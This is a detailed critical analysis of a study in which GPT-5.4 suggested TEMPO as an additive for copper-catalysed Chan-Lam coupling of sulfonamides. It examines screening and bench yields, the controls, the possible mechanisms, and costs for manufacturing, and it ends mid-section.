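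The dose trend is weaker evidence against a consistent measurement error, such as overlapping peaks, because the measured yields would then also rise with more TEMPO. The laboratory's longer analysis makes such an error less likely, but the laboratory reanalyzed the same reaction mixtures rather than repeating the reactions.

TEMPO very likely improves the yield under these conditions, but the size of the gain is less certain. Repeating the winning recipe and its control on new plates would give an estimate without the selection bias, and using new substrates would make the test stronger.

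### The choice of baseline

The control shows what TEMPO adds to one set of conditions. Those conditions were not the best earlier method for primary sulfonamides, so the comparison does not establish that the new recipe is better than that method. The control resembles the potassium carbonate conditions of Gandhi and colleagues more than their general recipe for flasks.

| | Gandhi's general recipe | Control in the second round | The tert-butoxide runs |
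|---|---|---|---|
| Copper(II) acetate | 20 mol% | 20 mol% | 20 mol% |
| Base, 2 eq. | potassium tert-butoxide | potassium carbonate | potassium tert-butoxide |
| Main solvent | ethanol | diglyme | n-butanol |
| Added water | 10 eq. | none | about 400 eq. |
| Gas | oxygen | air | air |
| Concentration | 100 mM | 14 mM | 14 mM |
| TEMPO | none | none | none or 25 mol% |

The last column describes the two runs closest to Gandhi's recipe. They differ only in the TEMPO, so comparing them could show whether a modest amount of it helps when a strong base and an alcohol are already present. The preprint does not discuss their results.

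A clear gain would suggest that TEMPO can improve conditions close to the best known ones. No gain could mean that TEMPO mainly compensates for a weaker base or a less suitable solvent, though a test with 25 mol% could not rule out a benefit at 2 eq. The extra water also complicates the interpretation.

GPT-5.4 had considered a similar test before the first round. In OpenAI's record of its reasoning, the model calls Gandhi's study "the direct benchmark" and plans two reactions with potassium tert-butoxide. It later removes them because they would change both the base and the solvent, making a difference from the main screen hard to explain. That objection does not apply when the two second-round runs are compared with each other.

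The yields alone are not enough to show that Gandhi's recipe is better. Gandhi's group mostly used 4-methoxyphenylboronic acid to test the range of sulfonamides, whereas the June 2026 screens included several pyridines and amines. Gandhi's group got only moderate yields when it coupled celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug with a primary sulfonamide group, to six complex boronic esters from a test collection designed at Merck. The June reactions were also about seven times more dilute.

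A fair comparison would test both recipes on the same substrates. Gandhi's group compared their own method with procedures from seven earlier reports, using the same two sulfonamides. No such comparison exists yet for the TEMPO recipe.

The screen also didn't test two simpler alternatives, extra boronic acid without TEMPO and pure oxygen. Adding more boronic acid is the usual remedy, but the control had only 1.29 eq., and the only set with 2 eq. also contained TEMPO. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit extra boronic acid alone would give. Maria also ran no reactions under pure oxygen, which had helped Han's group with sulfenamides, so Rzymkowski's group claim only an improvement over air alone.

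### What a 25% yield is worth

Medicinal chemists want conditions that can guarantee "enough" product, as Gandhi and colleagues put it. The later hand-run experiments used 0.225 mmol of sulfonamide. At that scale, a yield of 16.6% would give about 12 mg of a product with a molecular weight of 330, and a yield of 25.2% would give about 19 mg. Either amount could be enough for a first test if the chemist can purify the product without losing much of it.

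The number of couplings that work matters more. If a chemist planned 24 compounds similar to those in the screen, about nine would form in more than 30% yield with TEMPO, and about four without it. Even a 10% yield would give more than 7 mg in the example above, so the hit rate at 10% would better show how many failed couplings TEMPO could make usable. The published figures use only the 30% threshold.

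Molecule.one's Piotr Byrski told Buntz that the broad range of substrates makes the method "immediately usable in discovery". The method is easy to try, since a reaction on this scale needs only about 70 mg of TEMPO. But most pairs in the screen yielded 30% or less, so some couplings will probably remain difficult, especially with boronic acids like B01 and B07. Yields may be higher in flasks than in the tiny wells, which would make the method more useful than it appears from the averages.

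A manufacturer, by contrast, makes one compound many times, so an average over 96 pairs is a poor guide to the reaction it needs, and it can justify a long search for the best conditions. It also pays for material that does not become product, which at a 25.2% yield includes about three-quarters of the sulfonamide. For each kilogram of a product with a molecular weight of 330, the recipe would use nearly 4 kg of TEMPO and about half a kilogram of copper(II) acetate. The European Union classifies both solvents, DMA and diglyme, as toxic to reproduction.

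These are large drawbacks for a project whose original goal, according to Jastrzębski, was to improve Chan-Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. GPT-5.4's plans aimed for 1 mol% copper or less, and the optimized recipe uses 20 times that. OpenAI acknowledges that the work does not show that the method is suitable for manufacturing. Byrski describes it as a strong starting point for process development, particularly with the cheaper 4-hydroxy-TEMPO. A process chemist who took up the method would probably begin with the low-copper reactions and the two unfinished leads, and look for a single compound that couples far better than the average.

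## Bench-scale tests by human chemists

Chemists at Molecule.one also ran 14 couplings by hand in stirred glass vials, each with and without TEMPO. With TEMPO, 11 of the 14 substrate pairs gave more product, and eight gave more than twice as much.

### Why results from tiny wells need repeating

As OpenAI notes, very small reactions can produce artifacts that disappear at a larger scale. Stevens, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Factors to Consider for Synthesis in 1536-Well Plates*, describe a case from the drug company GSK. They made 696 compounds by amide coupling, which joins an amine to a carboxylic acid, in wells that held 5 µL each. With the amines as trifluoroacetate salts, 74% of the reactions gave no product, but with the free amines, 63% went more or less to completion.

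The chemists traced the salts' poor results in the wells to poor mixing rather than to the salts themselves. When they repeated some of the couplings in stirred vials, at 310 times the scale, the salts and the free amine both reacted completely. Shaking the plate fixed only some of the reactions, but drawing the liquid up and down three times after each addition brought all the test reactions to completion.

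The wells had therefore created a false difference between two recipes, the kind of error that would matter most for the TEMPO result. The same fault may not have occurred in Maria's wells, which held almost six times as much liquid as GSK's and were used for a different reaction. But it is possible, because Maria's plates also relied on a shaker during the reaction, and potassium carbonate barely dissolves in DMA and diglyme.

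Dosing errors are another risk. According to *Stick to the beads*, a review of ChemBeads, even small errors in reagent amounts can make a reaction fail or give a misleading result. Each well received about 0.11 mg of potassium carbonate on coated beads, while the chemists could weigh out 62.2 mg for each vial.

A real effect can also be hard to transfer. Padgham and Slater note in a review that scaling up from a high-throughput screen can require extensive re-optimization. Gandhi's group had to change both the solvent and the oxidant before their conditions worked reliably in flasks. Molecule.one's chemists changed much less, as the procedures from Rzymkowski and colleagues show:

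| | Well | Vial |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfonamide | 0.4 µmol | 0.225 mmol |
| Volume of liquid | 28.58 µL | 5.36 mL |
| Sulfonamide concentration | 14 mM | 42 mM |
| Mixing | plate shaker | magnetic stir bar |
| Air supply | air sealed in under foil | needle through the cap |

The base, the solvents, the 1.29 equivalents of boronic acid and the 18 hours at 60 °C stayed the same.

The controls depended on air for their oxidant. The space above the liquid in a 10 mL vial holds only about 0.04 mmol of oxygen, less than a fifth of the amount of sulfonamide, whereas a well filled with air would have held four times as much oxygen as sulfonamide. Any further oxygen had to enter the vial through the needle. If it entered too slowly, the controls were short of oxidant, and part of TEMPO's advantage came from making up the shortage. A control under pure oxygen would test this, but the chemists report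 none.

### Four pairs that had done well in the wells

For the first set, the chemists chose four pairs that had given relatively high yields with TEMPO in the first screening round. Each pair had a different sulfonamide and a different boronic acid. Before purifying the product, the chemists used liquid chromatography to compare its signal with that of an internal standard. After purification, they measured the yield by NMR.

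In the NMR method, chemists mix a weighed sample of the product with a weighed amount of a reference compound and compare the signals from their hydrogen atoms. The signal depends on the number of hydrogens, whatever the compound, so chemists can do the calculation without predicting how strongly the product absorbs light.

| Pair | Product | NMR yield without TEMPO | NMR yield with TEMPO | Signal ratio without TEMPO | Signal ratio with TEMPO |
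|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-bromo-N-(2-fluoropyridin-4-yl)benzenesulfonamide | 10% | 33% | 0.50 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 4-nitro-N-[6-(trifluoromethyl)pyridin-3-yl]benzenesulfonamide | 27% | 59% | 2.26 | 7.21 |
| 3 | 4-bromo-3-fluoro-N-phenylbenzenesulfonamide | 49% | 42% | 2.60 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 5-bromo-N-(6-chloropyridin-3-yl)thiophene-2-sulfonamide | 36% | 99% | 2.19 | 6.63 |

TEMPO more than doubled the yield for three pairs and slightly lowered it for the fourth. Three of the products contain bromine, which a chemist could use to attach another group in a later step.

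The controls contained 40 mol% copper and the TEMPO reactions only 10 mol%, because Rzymkowski and colleagues used the loading that had worked best for each in the first screen. This difference favours the controls, because copper can serve as the oxidant, and in the second screen extra copper improved the TEMPO-free reaction somewhat. At equal copper loading, TEMPO would therefore probably give larger gains for pairs 1, 2 and 4. Pair 3 may have done worse with TEMPO only because that reaction had a quarter of the copper.

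Extra copper could still have lowered the yield of a particular control, since Vantourout's group had found that Cu(I) converts boronic acid into phenol. The control for pair 1 yielded only 10%, half of what its copper could have produced without any air. Slow reoxidation alone is unlikely to explain such a low yield, and loss of the boronic acid may have contributed.

Pair 4 gave a 99% yield. If each TEMPO molecule takes one electron, the TEMPO and copper in that vial could account for a yield of about 55% at most. Oxygen from the air must have accounted for much of the rest, either by reoxidizing copper directly or by regenerating TEMPO. The 99% figure may be a few points too high, because extraction and column chromatography usually lose some material.

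For these four pairs, the chemists looked for couplings that worked well with TEMPO, so the average NMR yield of 58% can't be used to predict the yield of a new pair. They did not select for a large difference from the control, however, and pair 3 coupled equally well with and without TEMPO. The abstract calls all 14 pairs "representative", which overstates how typical these four are.

### Ten boronic acids at equal copper

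The second set is a better test of TEMPO itself because both reactions in each comparison contained 20 mol% copper. Nine of the ten boronic acids were new to the project. The chemists chose them to cover a range of electronic properties, functional groups and heteroaromatic rings, and paired each with one of two sulfonamides. They measured only the signal ratio.

| Pair | Boronic acid | Signal ratio without TEMPO | Signal ratio with TEMPO | Fold change |
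|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | electron-poor | 0.79 | 2.17 | 2.7 |
| 6 | electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.23 | 1.6 |
| 7 | electron-poor | 2.00 | 3.57 | 1.8 |
| 8 | electron-rich | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| 9 | electron-rich | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 10 | electron-poor | 1.03 | 2.17 | 2.1 |
| 11 | electron-poor | 1.30 | 3.85 | 3.0 |
| 12 | electron-poor | 0.42 | 7.69 | 18.3 |
| 13 | electron-rich | 7.14 | 12.50 | 1.8 |
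| 14 | electron-poor | 1.69 | 3.57 | 2.1 |

Eight of the ten ratios rose, five of them more than twofold. In the first set, three of the four rose, all more than threefold. Across both sets, 11 of the 14 pairs improved, eight of them more than twofold. The three exceptions are pairs 3, 8 and 9, the same ones that Buntz lists from OpenAI's chart.

If TEMPO made no difference and each pair were equally likely to improve or worsen, 11 or more of the 14 pairs would improve about 3% of the time. The size of the gains makes chance an even less likely explanation.

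Pair 12 stands out, with an 18-fold rise. This coupling may need TEMPO, or its control may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a weighing error. Pair 12 raises the mean fold change from 1.8 for the other nine pairs to 3.5 for all ten. The median for all ten is 1.9, in line with the roughly twofold increase that Rzymkowski and colleagues report.

### Where TEMPO did not help

All seven electron-poor boronic acids in the second set gave more product with TEMPO, as did the three in the first set, which are pyridines with fluorine, chlorine or a trifluoromethyl group. Of the other four boronic acids, only the one in pair 13 improved. If the three pairs that did not improve were distributed at random among the 14, all three would fall in this group of four about 1% of the time. The plates had shown the same tendency, but they did not include most of these boronic acids.

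The pattern makes chemical sense because, as Vijayan and colleagues noted, an electron-poor aryl group makes the copper attached to it harder to oxidize. These couplings therefore have the most to gain from an added oxidant, and those of electron-rich boronic acids should benefit less. That could explain why TEMPO made little difference for pair 8, but not why pair 9 gave about three-quarters less product with it. Rzymkowski's group does not explain the loss.

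Pair 9 also shows why a chemist should not add TEMPO by default. The chemists tested each boronic acid with only one sulfonamide, so the boronic acid may not be the cause of the result. Testing the boronic acid from pair 9 with the other sulfonamide would help to show whether it is.

### Signal ratios and single runs

OpenAI describes the result as higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs, but for ten of those pairs the chemists report only a signal ratio, not a yield. The ratio allows a fair comparison of two reactions that make the same product, but it cannot be used to rank reactions that make different products. In the first set, signal ratios of 1.87, 2.12, 2.19 and 2.26 corresponded to NMR yields of 33%, 42%, 36% and 27%. The ratio of 12.50 for pair 13 therefore does not necessarily mean an excellent yield, and some of the couplings whose ratio doubled may still give little product.

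The four pairs with both measurements give some idea of how far to trust the ratios:

| Pair | Fold change by signal ratio | Fold change by NMR yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The chromatography signal and the NMR yield change in the same direction in every case, but the signal always changes more, and considerably more for pair 2. Neither method is clearly right, because uneven losses during purification would distort the NMR yields. If the signal exaggerated every gain in the second set as much as it may have for pair 2, all eight improvements would remain, but only those for pairs 11 and 12 would still be at least twofold, with pair 5 just below that.

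Every ratio above 1 in the second set equals 1 divided by a number with two decimals (12.50 is 1 ÷ 0.08), so the chemists probably rounded the inverse ratio to two decimals before converting it. This rounding makes the 12.50 uncertain by about 6% but does not change either count.

A larger weakness is that Rzymkowski and colleagues report one value for each reaction and mention no repeats, so the variation from vial to vial is unknown. The count of 11 improvements is fairly robust because even the smallest gain was 1.6-fold, but the count of eight is less so. Pairs 10 and 14 rose only 2.1-fold, and an error of about 6% could bring either down to twofold.

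The chemists also left several claims from the plates unchecked at the bench. They report no amounts of phenol or diarylated product from the vials, and they ran no vials with the cheaper 4-hydroxy-TEMPO. They confirmed the products of the first set by NMR but give no NMR data for the second. They also do not compare the four NMR yields with the plate estimates for the same pairs, which would have given outsiders a first check on Molecule.one's confidential yield calculation. As of December 2026, Molecule.one's list of publications included no further paper on the TEMPO coupling.

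### How much TEMPO was in the vials?

The preprint and its supporting information give different amounts of TEMPO for the second set. The preprint gives 2 eq., which would weigh about 70 mg. The written procedure in the supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues gives 35.2 mg (0.225 mmol), which is 1 eq.

The weight, molar amount and equivalents in the procedure are all consistent, so a single mistyped digit cannot explain the difference. But the text is almost identical to the procedure for the first set, which did use 1 eq. The chemists may have copied it and updated only the copper.

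The controls contained no TEMPO, so the comparison with them holds whichever amount the chemists used. The discrepancy matters more for the optimized recipe, which combines 20 mol% copper with 2 eq. of TEMPO. If the preprint is right, the chemists tested that recipe in vials with ten boronic acids, but if the written procedure is right, they tested it only in the wells and got the gains in the vials with half as much TEMPO. A chemist who wants to use the method could run one coupling with each amount, since the smaller, cheaper amount might work just as well.

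## What TEMPO does in the reaction

Chemists do not yet know how TEMPO improves the coupling. Rzymkowski and colleagues call its precise role "unresolved", and OpenAI lists finding out why the additives work as one of the next steps. The screens measured how much product and phenol each well contained after 18 hours, but not how quickly or by what route these compounds formed. The results can therefore count against some explanations but cannot prove any of them.

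### Four possible roles

The simplest possibility is that TEMPO oxidizes Cu(I) back to Cu(II). Janabel and Amatov (2026) describe TEMPO as a mild one-electron oxidant in *Harnessing redox properties of organic persistent radicals in SET-induced transformations*. If air reoxidizes copper too slowly, TEMPO should raise the yield and reduce the formation of phenol, which Vantourout's group traced mainly to Cu(I) that has not yet been reoxidized.

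TEMPO could instead protect the boronic acid from peroxides and copper-oxygen species, which can form when air oxidizes copper and may attack the acid. Schütze, Jux and colleagues (2025) note in *Tuning Reactivity in Cu/TEMPO Catalyzed Alcohol Oxidation Reactions* that some of them had earlier trapped two such copper-oxygen species, in which oxygen or hydroxide bridges a pair of copper atoms. In alcohol oxidation, TEMPO-H gives hydrogen to a copper-oxygen species. If it did the same in the Chan-Lam coupling, it could destroy that species before the species reached the boronic acid. TEMPO would then reduce phenol formation in air but offer no such protection without oxygen, because the harmful species would not form.

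TEMPO may also trap radicals. It combines with carbon radicals almost as fast as the two can meet in solution. If some of the boronic acid breaks down into aryl radicals, TEMPO could stop them from forming other by-products, and the mixture should then contain compounds with an aryl group attached to TEMPO's oxygen. But if the coupling itself depended on free aryl radicals, TEMPO should lower the yield. It raised the yield for most substrates, so free aryl radicals are probably not part of the main route to the product.

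Finally, TEMPO could bind copper as a ligand, which might break up the inactive copper pairs or make Cu(I) easier to oxidize. Binding is hard to distinguish from oxidation by TEMPO, because an additive can help air reoxidize copper without taking any electrons itself. *Mechanism of Cu-Catalyzed Iododeboronation* describes an example from a related copper reaction that replaces the boron group with iodine. Copper(I) acetate did not oxidize in air alone, but it did when the chemists added acetic acid and phenanthroline, an ordinary ligand.

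### Why a mild oxidant can help where a strong one harms

The stronger oxidants in the first screen lowered the yield and often increased phenol formation, while TEMPO gave less phenol than the control without an added oxidant. This suggests that slow copper reoxidation was not the only problem, because the stronger oxidants should have helped with that too.

Strong oxidants can attack the boronic acid directly. With hydrogen peroxide, for example, a peroxide ion binds to the boron, and the aryl group moves from boron to the neighbouring oxygen as the weak oxygen-oxygen bond breaks. Reaction with water then releases the phenol. None of these steps needs copper. Oxone and persulfate also contain oxygen-oxygen bonds, and percarbonate releases hydrogen peroxide.

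TEMPO has no oxygen-oxygen bond, and its methyl groups crowd its only oxygen. It could therefore be strong enough to oxidize Cu(I) but too unreactive to do much damage to the boronic acid. Janabel and Amatov similarly say that stable radicals in general are often selective because they are mild. The result with tert-butyl peroxide also fits this explanation. Bulky groups shield the peroxide's oxygen-oxygen bond, and the mean yield with this additive was close to the control's.

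The added water in some of these wells, and any strong oxidant left over before analysis, probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat.

Benzoquinone is harder to explain, because it is mild but lowered the yield. According to OpenAI's record of GPT-5.4's reasoning, the model had planned for the possibility that both compounds would help or that only benzoquinone would, but only TEMPO did.

Benzoquinone may have failed because it becomes hydroquinone when it accepts two electrons, and hydroquinone has two phenol groups that could couple with the boronic acid. In the second round, Maria ran two sets of conditions with 10 mol% copper and 50 mol% TEMPO, one of which also contained 50 mol% benzoquinone. A lower yield with benzoquinone would show that it interferes with a reaction that otherwise works. The preprint does not discuss the result.

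### How much phenol TEMPO prevented

The second round gives the clearest figures, because the base, solvents and copper loading stayed the same. Rzymkowski and colleagues report that, at 20 mol% copper, the mean estimated yield of oxidative deboronation fell from 37.3% without TEMPO to 30.2% with 2 eq, a reduction of about a fifth. Even with TEMPO, the wells contained more phenol on average than coupled product, whose mean yield was 25.3%.

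Too little diaryl ether formed to explain the whole drop in free phenol. Phenol is consumed when it couples with more boronic acid to form this ether, but the mean yield of the side reaction, called oxidative homocoupling, was between 2.2% and 5.9% in the conditions the group compared. Even if TEMPO had raised that yield from 2.2% to 5.9%, the total of phenol and ether, counting one phenol for each ether, would still have fallen from 39.5% to 36.1%.

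Like the product yields, these figures are estimates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the amounts.

### What TEMPO's relatives rule out

Maria also tested three compounds with the same crowded six-membered ring as TEMPO. Each reaction contained 1 eq. of the additive and 10 mol% copper, and the other conditions were identical.

| Additive | Difference from TEMPO | Coupled product | Oxidative deboronation |
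|---|---|---|---|
| 4-hydroxy-TEMPO | hydroxyl group on the far side of the ring | about the same | slightly more |
| 4-oxo-TEMPO | C=O group on the far side of the ring | much less | much more |
| 1,2,2,6,6-Pentamethylpiperidine (PMP) | methyl group instead of oxygen on the nitrogen, so not a radical | much less | much more |

The result with PMP shows that not every bulky piperidine would work. PMP is also a base, so the result makes it unlikely that TEMPO helps simply as an extra hindered amine. But PMP lacks both the unpaired electron and the oxygen through which TEMPO could bind copper, so the result cannot show whether TEMPO works by binding copper or by oxidizing it.

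4-Oxo-TEMPO is the more informative comparison because it has the same N-O radical as TEMPO. An N-O radical is evidently not enough on its own. The result also counts against radical trapping as TEMPO's main role, since a change on the far side of the ring should barely affect how well the N-O group traps carbon radicals.

The same result is hard to explain if TEMPO simply reoxidizes Cu(I). The C=O group in 4-oxo-TEMPO pulls electrons towards itself, so the molecule should accept one from Cu(I) at least as easily as TEMPO does. The C=O group should also make the oxygen of the N-O group a weaker ligand. If TEMPO has to bind copper before it can take an electron, this weaker binding could explain why 4-oxo-TEMPO did worse, and binding and reoxidation would then be two parts of one role.

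A more ordinary explanation is that 4-oxo-TEMPO decomposed during the reaction. The hydrogens next to its C=O group are acidic, so potassium carbonate at 60 °C might break it down. Measuring how much remained after 18 hours would test this, but Rzymkowski's group report no such measurement.

4-Hydroxy-TEMPO gave about as much product as TEMPO, so the ring can carry a polar group without losing the benefit. It also gave slightly more phenol, which is weak evidence that the amount of phenol does not strictly determine the yield.

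### Counting electrons

Each coupling removes two electrons, and each TEMPO molecule can take one of them as it becomes TEMPO-H. If TEMPO were the only oxidant, the overall reaction would be:

R-SO2NH2 + Ar-B(OH)2 + 2 TEMPO + H2O → R-SO2NH-Ar + B(OH)3 + 2 TEMPO-H

The 2 eq. of TEMPO in the best recipe could therefore do all the oxidation needed for a 100% yield. The wells also contained air, so it is only an inference that TEMPO did so.

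Air was already causing much oxidation in the control. Turning a boronic acid into a phenol removes two electrons, as the coupling does. If the phenol yields are relative to the sulfonamide, like the product yields, about 54 two-electron oxidations took place in the control at 20 mol% copper for every 100 sulfonamide molecules (17 couplings and 37 conversions to phenol). The copper alone could account for 10 of them, so oxygen must have driven most of the rest. More than two-thirds of the oxidations produced phenol.

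TEMPO can either act as the sole oxidant or pass electrons from the reaction to oxygen. Janabel and Amatov describe a reaction from Armido Studer's group that joins two aryl groups from Grignard reagents, which are reactive magnesium compounds. This reaction also removes two electrons, and the chemists used 2 eq. of TEMPO. When they bubbled dry oxygen through the mixture, a catalytic amount was enough because the oxygen regenerated the TEMPO.

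In the Chan-Lam screen, the mean yield was highest at the largest dose of TEMPO, which suggests that air did not regenerate it efficiently. If it had, a small amount should have given most of the benefit. But a shortage of TEMPO does not easily explain why 2 eq. worked better than 1 eq., since a mean yield of 25% requires only about 0.5 eq. The second equivalent may have helped by raising the concentration of TEMPO, so that it reacted with Cu(I) sooner. If TEMPO was also the oxidant for phenol formation, the average requirement would rise to about 1.1 eq., and some wells with 1 eq. could have run out.

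Even if the reaction needed 2 eq. of TEMPO, that would not prove that both molecules act as oxidants. Janabel and Amatov also describe reactions in which one TEMPO molecule removes an electron from a carbanion, a negatively charged carbon compound, and a second traps the resulting radical.

### Is less phenol the cause or the result?

Rzymkowski's group suggest that TEMPO may help by limiting the breakdown of the boronic acid, but say this needs further mechanistic study. They also argue that TEMPO does more than act as an oxidant for copper, because other oxidants did not help.

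The drop in phenol could instead be a result of faster coupling, because boronic acid that has coupled can no longer become phenol. *Cu(OTf)2‐Mediated Cross‐Coupling of Nitriles and N‐Heterocycles with Arylboronic Acids* reports that acetamide, another weak nitrogen nucleophile, gave no coupled product with copper(II) triflate in toluene, and almost all the boronic acid ended up as phenol or plain arene.

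The mean yields allow a rough check. The wells started with 129 boronic acid molecules for every 100 of sulfonamide. Without TEMPO, about 17 of the 129 coupled and 37 became phenol. If all the boronic acid had reacted by the end, the other 75 were lost in other ways. With TEMPO, about 9 more coupled and 7 fewer became phenol.

If TEMPO had only kept those 7 molecules from becoming phenol, about one of them would have coupled and the rest would have been lost in other ways, given the control's ratio of 17 couplings to 75 other losses. Protecting the boronic acid from oxidation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. If TEMPO had only made the coupling faster, all the other outcomes would have shrunk in proportion, and phenol would have fallen to about 34%. It fell somewhat further, to 30%.

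The calculation cannot exclude either explanation because it treats 96 very different pairs as one average reaction. In a pair that loses boronic acid almost entirely to phenol, each molecule saved would have a much better chance of coupling. But if boronic acid was left unreacted at the end, a shortage of it did not limit the yield, and protecting it would matter even less. The preprint does not give the amount left.

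Faster reoxidation of copper could produce both effects, because it would leave more Cu(II) for the coupling and less Cu(I) to make phenol. Vantourout and colleagues reported a similar result when they replaced triethylamine with boric acid, which speeds up reoxidation, and used 2 eq. of the amine being coupled instead of excess boronic acid. The coupling with piperidine then took 2 hours instead of 16 and gave a much smaller share of by-products. Because they changed two things, however, faster reoxidation may not explain all of the improvement.

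The large gains with electron-poor boronic acids also fit this explanation. *Recent advances in electrochemical copper catalysis for modern organic synthesis* describes a method that Gale-Day and colleagues developed in 2019 for coupling anilines. An electrode turns unstable Cu(I) into copper metal, which limits side reactions, and releases the copper again when the current reverses. This method controls Cu(I) quite differently from TEMPO, but it also worked with electron-poor boronic acids, although it coupled them with anilines rather than sulfonamides.

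The results so far therefore best fit the explanation that TEMPO reoxidizes Cu(I), perhaps after binding to it. The main difficulty for this explanation is 4-oxo-TEMPO, and nobody has reported observing TEMPO oxidize copper under these conditions.

### Experiments that would separate the roles

None of the 105 sets of conditions in the two screens excluded oxygen or left out the sulfonamide, so a few small experiments could add a lot to what is known about TEMPO's role. The table gives the expected results for each possible role, assuming it is TEMPO's only one.

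| Experiment | Reoxidizes Cu(I) | Removes peroxides or copper-oxygen species | Traps radicals | Binds copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling under argon with 20 mol% copper and 2 eq. of TEMPO | yield can exceed 10% | at most 10% | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Cu(I) acetate and TEMPO under argon | Cu(II) forms | no Cu(II) | no Cu(II) | a new Cu(I) complex, but no Cu(II) |
| Rate at the very start of the coupling | little change | little change | little change | may change at once |
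| Boronic acid, copper and TEMPO in air, without sulfonamide | less phenol | less phenol | aryl-TEMPO compounds | hard to predict |

The run under argon is the most direct test of TEMPO's role. The copper alone can support a yield of only 10%, so a clearly higher yield would mean that TEMPO was acting as an oxidant. Repeating the run with 20 mol% TEMPO would check the electron count, because the TEMPO and copper together could then support a yield of only about 20%.

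Running the reaction without the sulfonamide would test whether TEMPO lowers the amount of phenol only by speeding up the coupling. If the amount still fell, TEMPO must protect the boronic acid in some other way. Vantourout's group has already run a similar experiment without TEMPO, in which Cu(I) produced far more phenol than Cu(II). If TEMPO oxidizes Cu(I) quickly, adding it to the Cu(I) mixture should bring the phenol down towards the Cu(II) level. Comparing reactions under air and argon would then show whether oxygen was involved in turning the boronic acid into phenol.

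Chemists could test whether TEMPO oxidizes Cu(I) with electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy, which detects both TEMPO and single Cu(II) atoms. If the oxidation occurs, the TEMPO signal should shrink as the Cu(II) signal grows. But TEMPO can also lose its normal signal by binding to Cu(II), so chemists would need to measure TEMPO-H separately to confirm the reaction.

Kinetic measurements would show when TEMPO begins to make a difference. At the start, all the copper is Cu(II) and needs no reoxidation. If TEMPO acts on Cu(I), the reactions with and without it should begin at about the same rate and then diverge. If it helps the aryl group move to copper, the difference should appear immediately. Kinetic measurements can also reveal unexpected species that affect the rate, such as the adduct of aniline and phenylboronic acid that Schaper's group identified this way in *Chan–Evans–Lam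 Couplings with Copper Iminoarylsulfonate Complexes*.

The iododeboronation study shows how to test bond formation separately from reoxidation. At 10 mol%, a copper-phenanthroline complex gave only a 6% yield. A full equivalent under inert gas gave 51%, so the complex could form the product but could not return to its active state. Adding extra phenanthroline raised the catalytic yield to 70%. A similar test for sulfonamides would use 2 eq. of copper under argon, so the reaction would not need reoxidation. If TEMPO no longer helped, its main role would probably be to reoxidize copper.

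Molecule.one may be able to check for radical trapping without running new reactions, by searching its existing mass spectrometry data for aryl-TEMPO compounds. According to the supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues, the spectrometer scanned from 50 to 1,000 mass units, which should cover most of these compounds. GPT-5.4's plans included such a search, but the preprint reports no result. The bench reaction for pair 9, in which TEMPO cut the product by about three-quarters, would be a good place to start.

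### The practical case for 4-hydroxy-TEMPO

The reaction uses 2 eq. of TEMPO, which is a large amount to buy and then remove. 4-Hydroxy-TEMPO is cheaper and easier to remove. Rzymkowski and colleagues attribute its lower price to its wide availability from the polymer industry, and note that the saving depends on the scale. It weighs only about 10% more per molecule than TEMPO, so comparing prices per kilogram gives a fair estimate of the saving.

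Ease of removing the additive may matter as much as its price. TEMPO dissolves well in organic solvents and tends to stay with the product. The hydroxyl group makes 4-hydroxy-TEMPO more soluble in water, so a chemist should be able to wash much of it out. That group could also be used to attach the additive to a solid, which a manufacturer could filter off and perhaps reuse.

Industry has used 4-hydroxy-TEMPO in other oxidations. Rzymkowski's group cite a continuous process, described by Fritz-Langhals in 2005, that uses it as a catalyst for oxidizing alcohols, with bleach as the main oxidant. The coupling used a full equivalent of 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, so there would be much more of it to buy, recover or discard for the same quantity of product.

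The hydroxyl group of 4-hydroxy-TEMPO could also be oxidized, since copper and TEMPO together oxidize alcohols. This would produce 4-oxo-TEMPO, which worked poorly. The oxidation is probably slow, because 4-hydroxy-TEMPO is a secondary alcohol (its hydroxyl-bearing carbon is attached to two other carbons). According to *Redox-active molecules as organocatalysts for selective oxidative transformations*, copper-aminoxyl systems can oxidize primary alcohols selectively in the presence of secondary ones. A sulfonamide or boronic acid with a primary alcohol group may therefore be oxidized with either additive.

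The evidence for 4-hydroxy-TEMPO in this coupling comes only from the tiny wells, with 1 eq. of the additive and 10 mol% copper. Maria did not test it in the optimized recipe, which uses twice as much additive and copper, and the chemists did not try it in the vials. They also report no extraction data. In the bench reactions with TEMPO, they washed the mixture with water containing EDTA and purified the product by column chromatography, which is expensive on a large scale. A first test for manufacturing would be to run one good substrate pair with 4-hydroxy-TEMPO on a scale of several grams and measure how much additive and copper remain in the product after washing alone.

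## Why chemists called the additive surprising

The two companies behind the result both used the word "surprising", but for different things. OpenAI applied it to the additive, the hypothesis and GPT-5.4's suggestion, which it says chemists found "both surprising and interesting". It does not name these chemists, but they were probably the ones who reviewed the model's proposals. Rzymkowski and colleagues used the word for their experimental results, in which TEMPO was a "surprising yet uniquely effective additive". Jastrzębski also meant the effect on yield. No named chemist from outside the companies is known to have used the word.

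### An unusual suggestion

Chemists had used air, which is free, as the oxidant in this reaction from the start. In 1998, Lam and colleagues left their couplings exposed to it. When Lam's group later compared oxidants, TEMPO only occasionally did better than oxygen, and Rzymkowski's group think that is why air became the "entrenched" choice. A chemist who wanted a more oxidizing mixture would usually have tried pure oxygen or a bulky peroxide rather than TEMPO.

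According to Jastrzębski, TEMPO was more familiar in Chan-Lam coupling as a test for radicals. Chemists usually run this test on a coupling that already works well, and one that gives a 90% yield has little room to improve. They could easily have missed a benefit that appears mainly with difficult substrates.

TEMPO was already well known. Janabel and Amatov write that TEMPO and its derivatives have historically dominated the use of stable radicals in synthesis, and chemists had long used it with copper to oxidize alcohols. But proposing it for a coupling that normally runs in air was unusual.

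Molecule.one's leaders disagree about how strongly GPT-5.4 predicted that TEMPO would work. Piotr Byrski told Buntz that the model's hypothesis was that "TEMPO-like mild oxidants" would improve both the yield and the side products. Jastrzębski writes that the system initially doubted TEMPO would help, and the reasoning record from OpenAI supports his account.

### One oxidant out of ten

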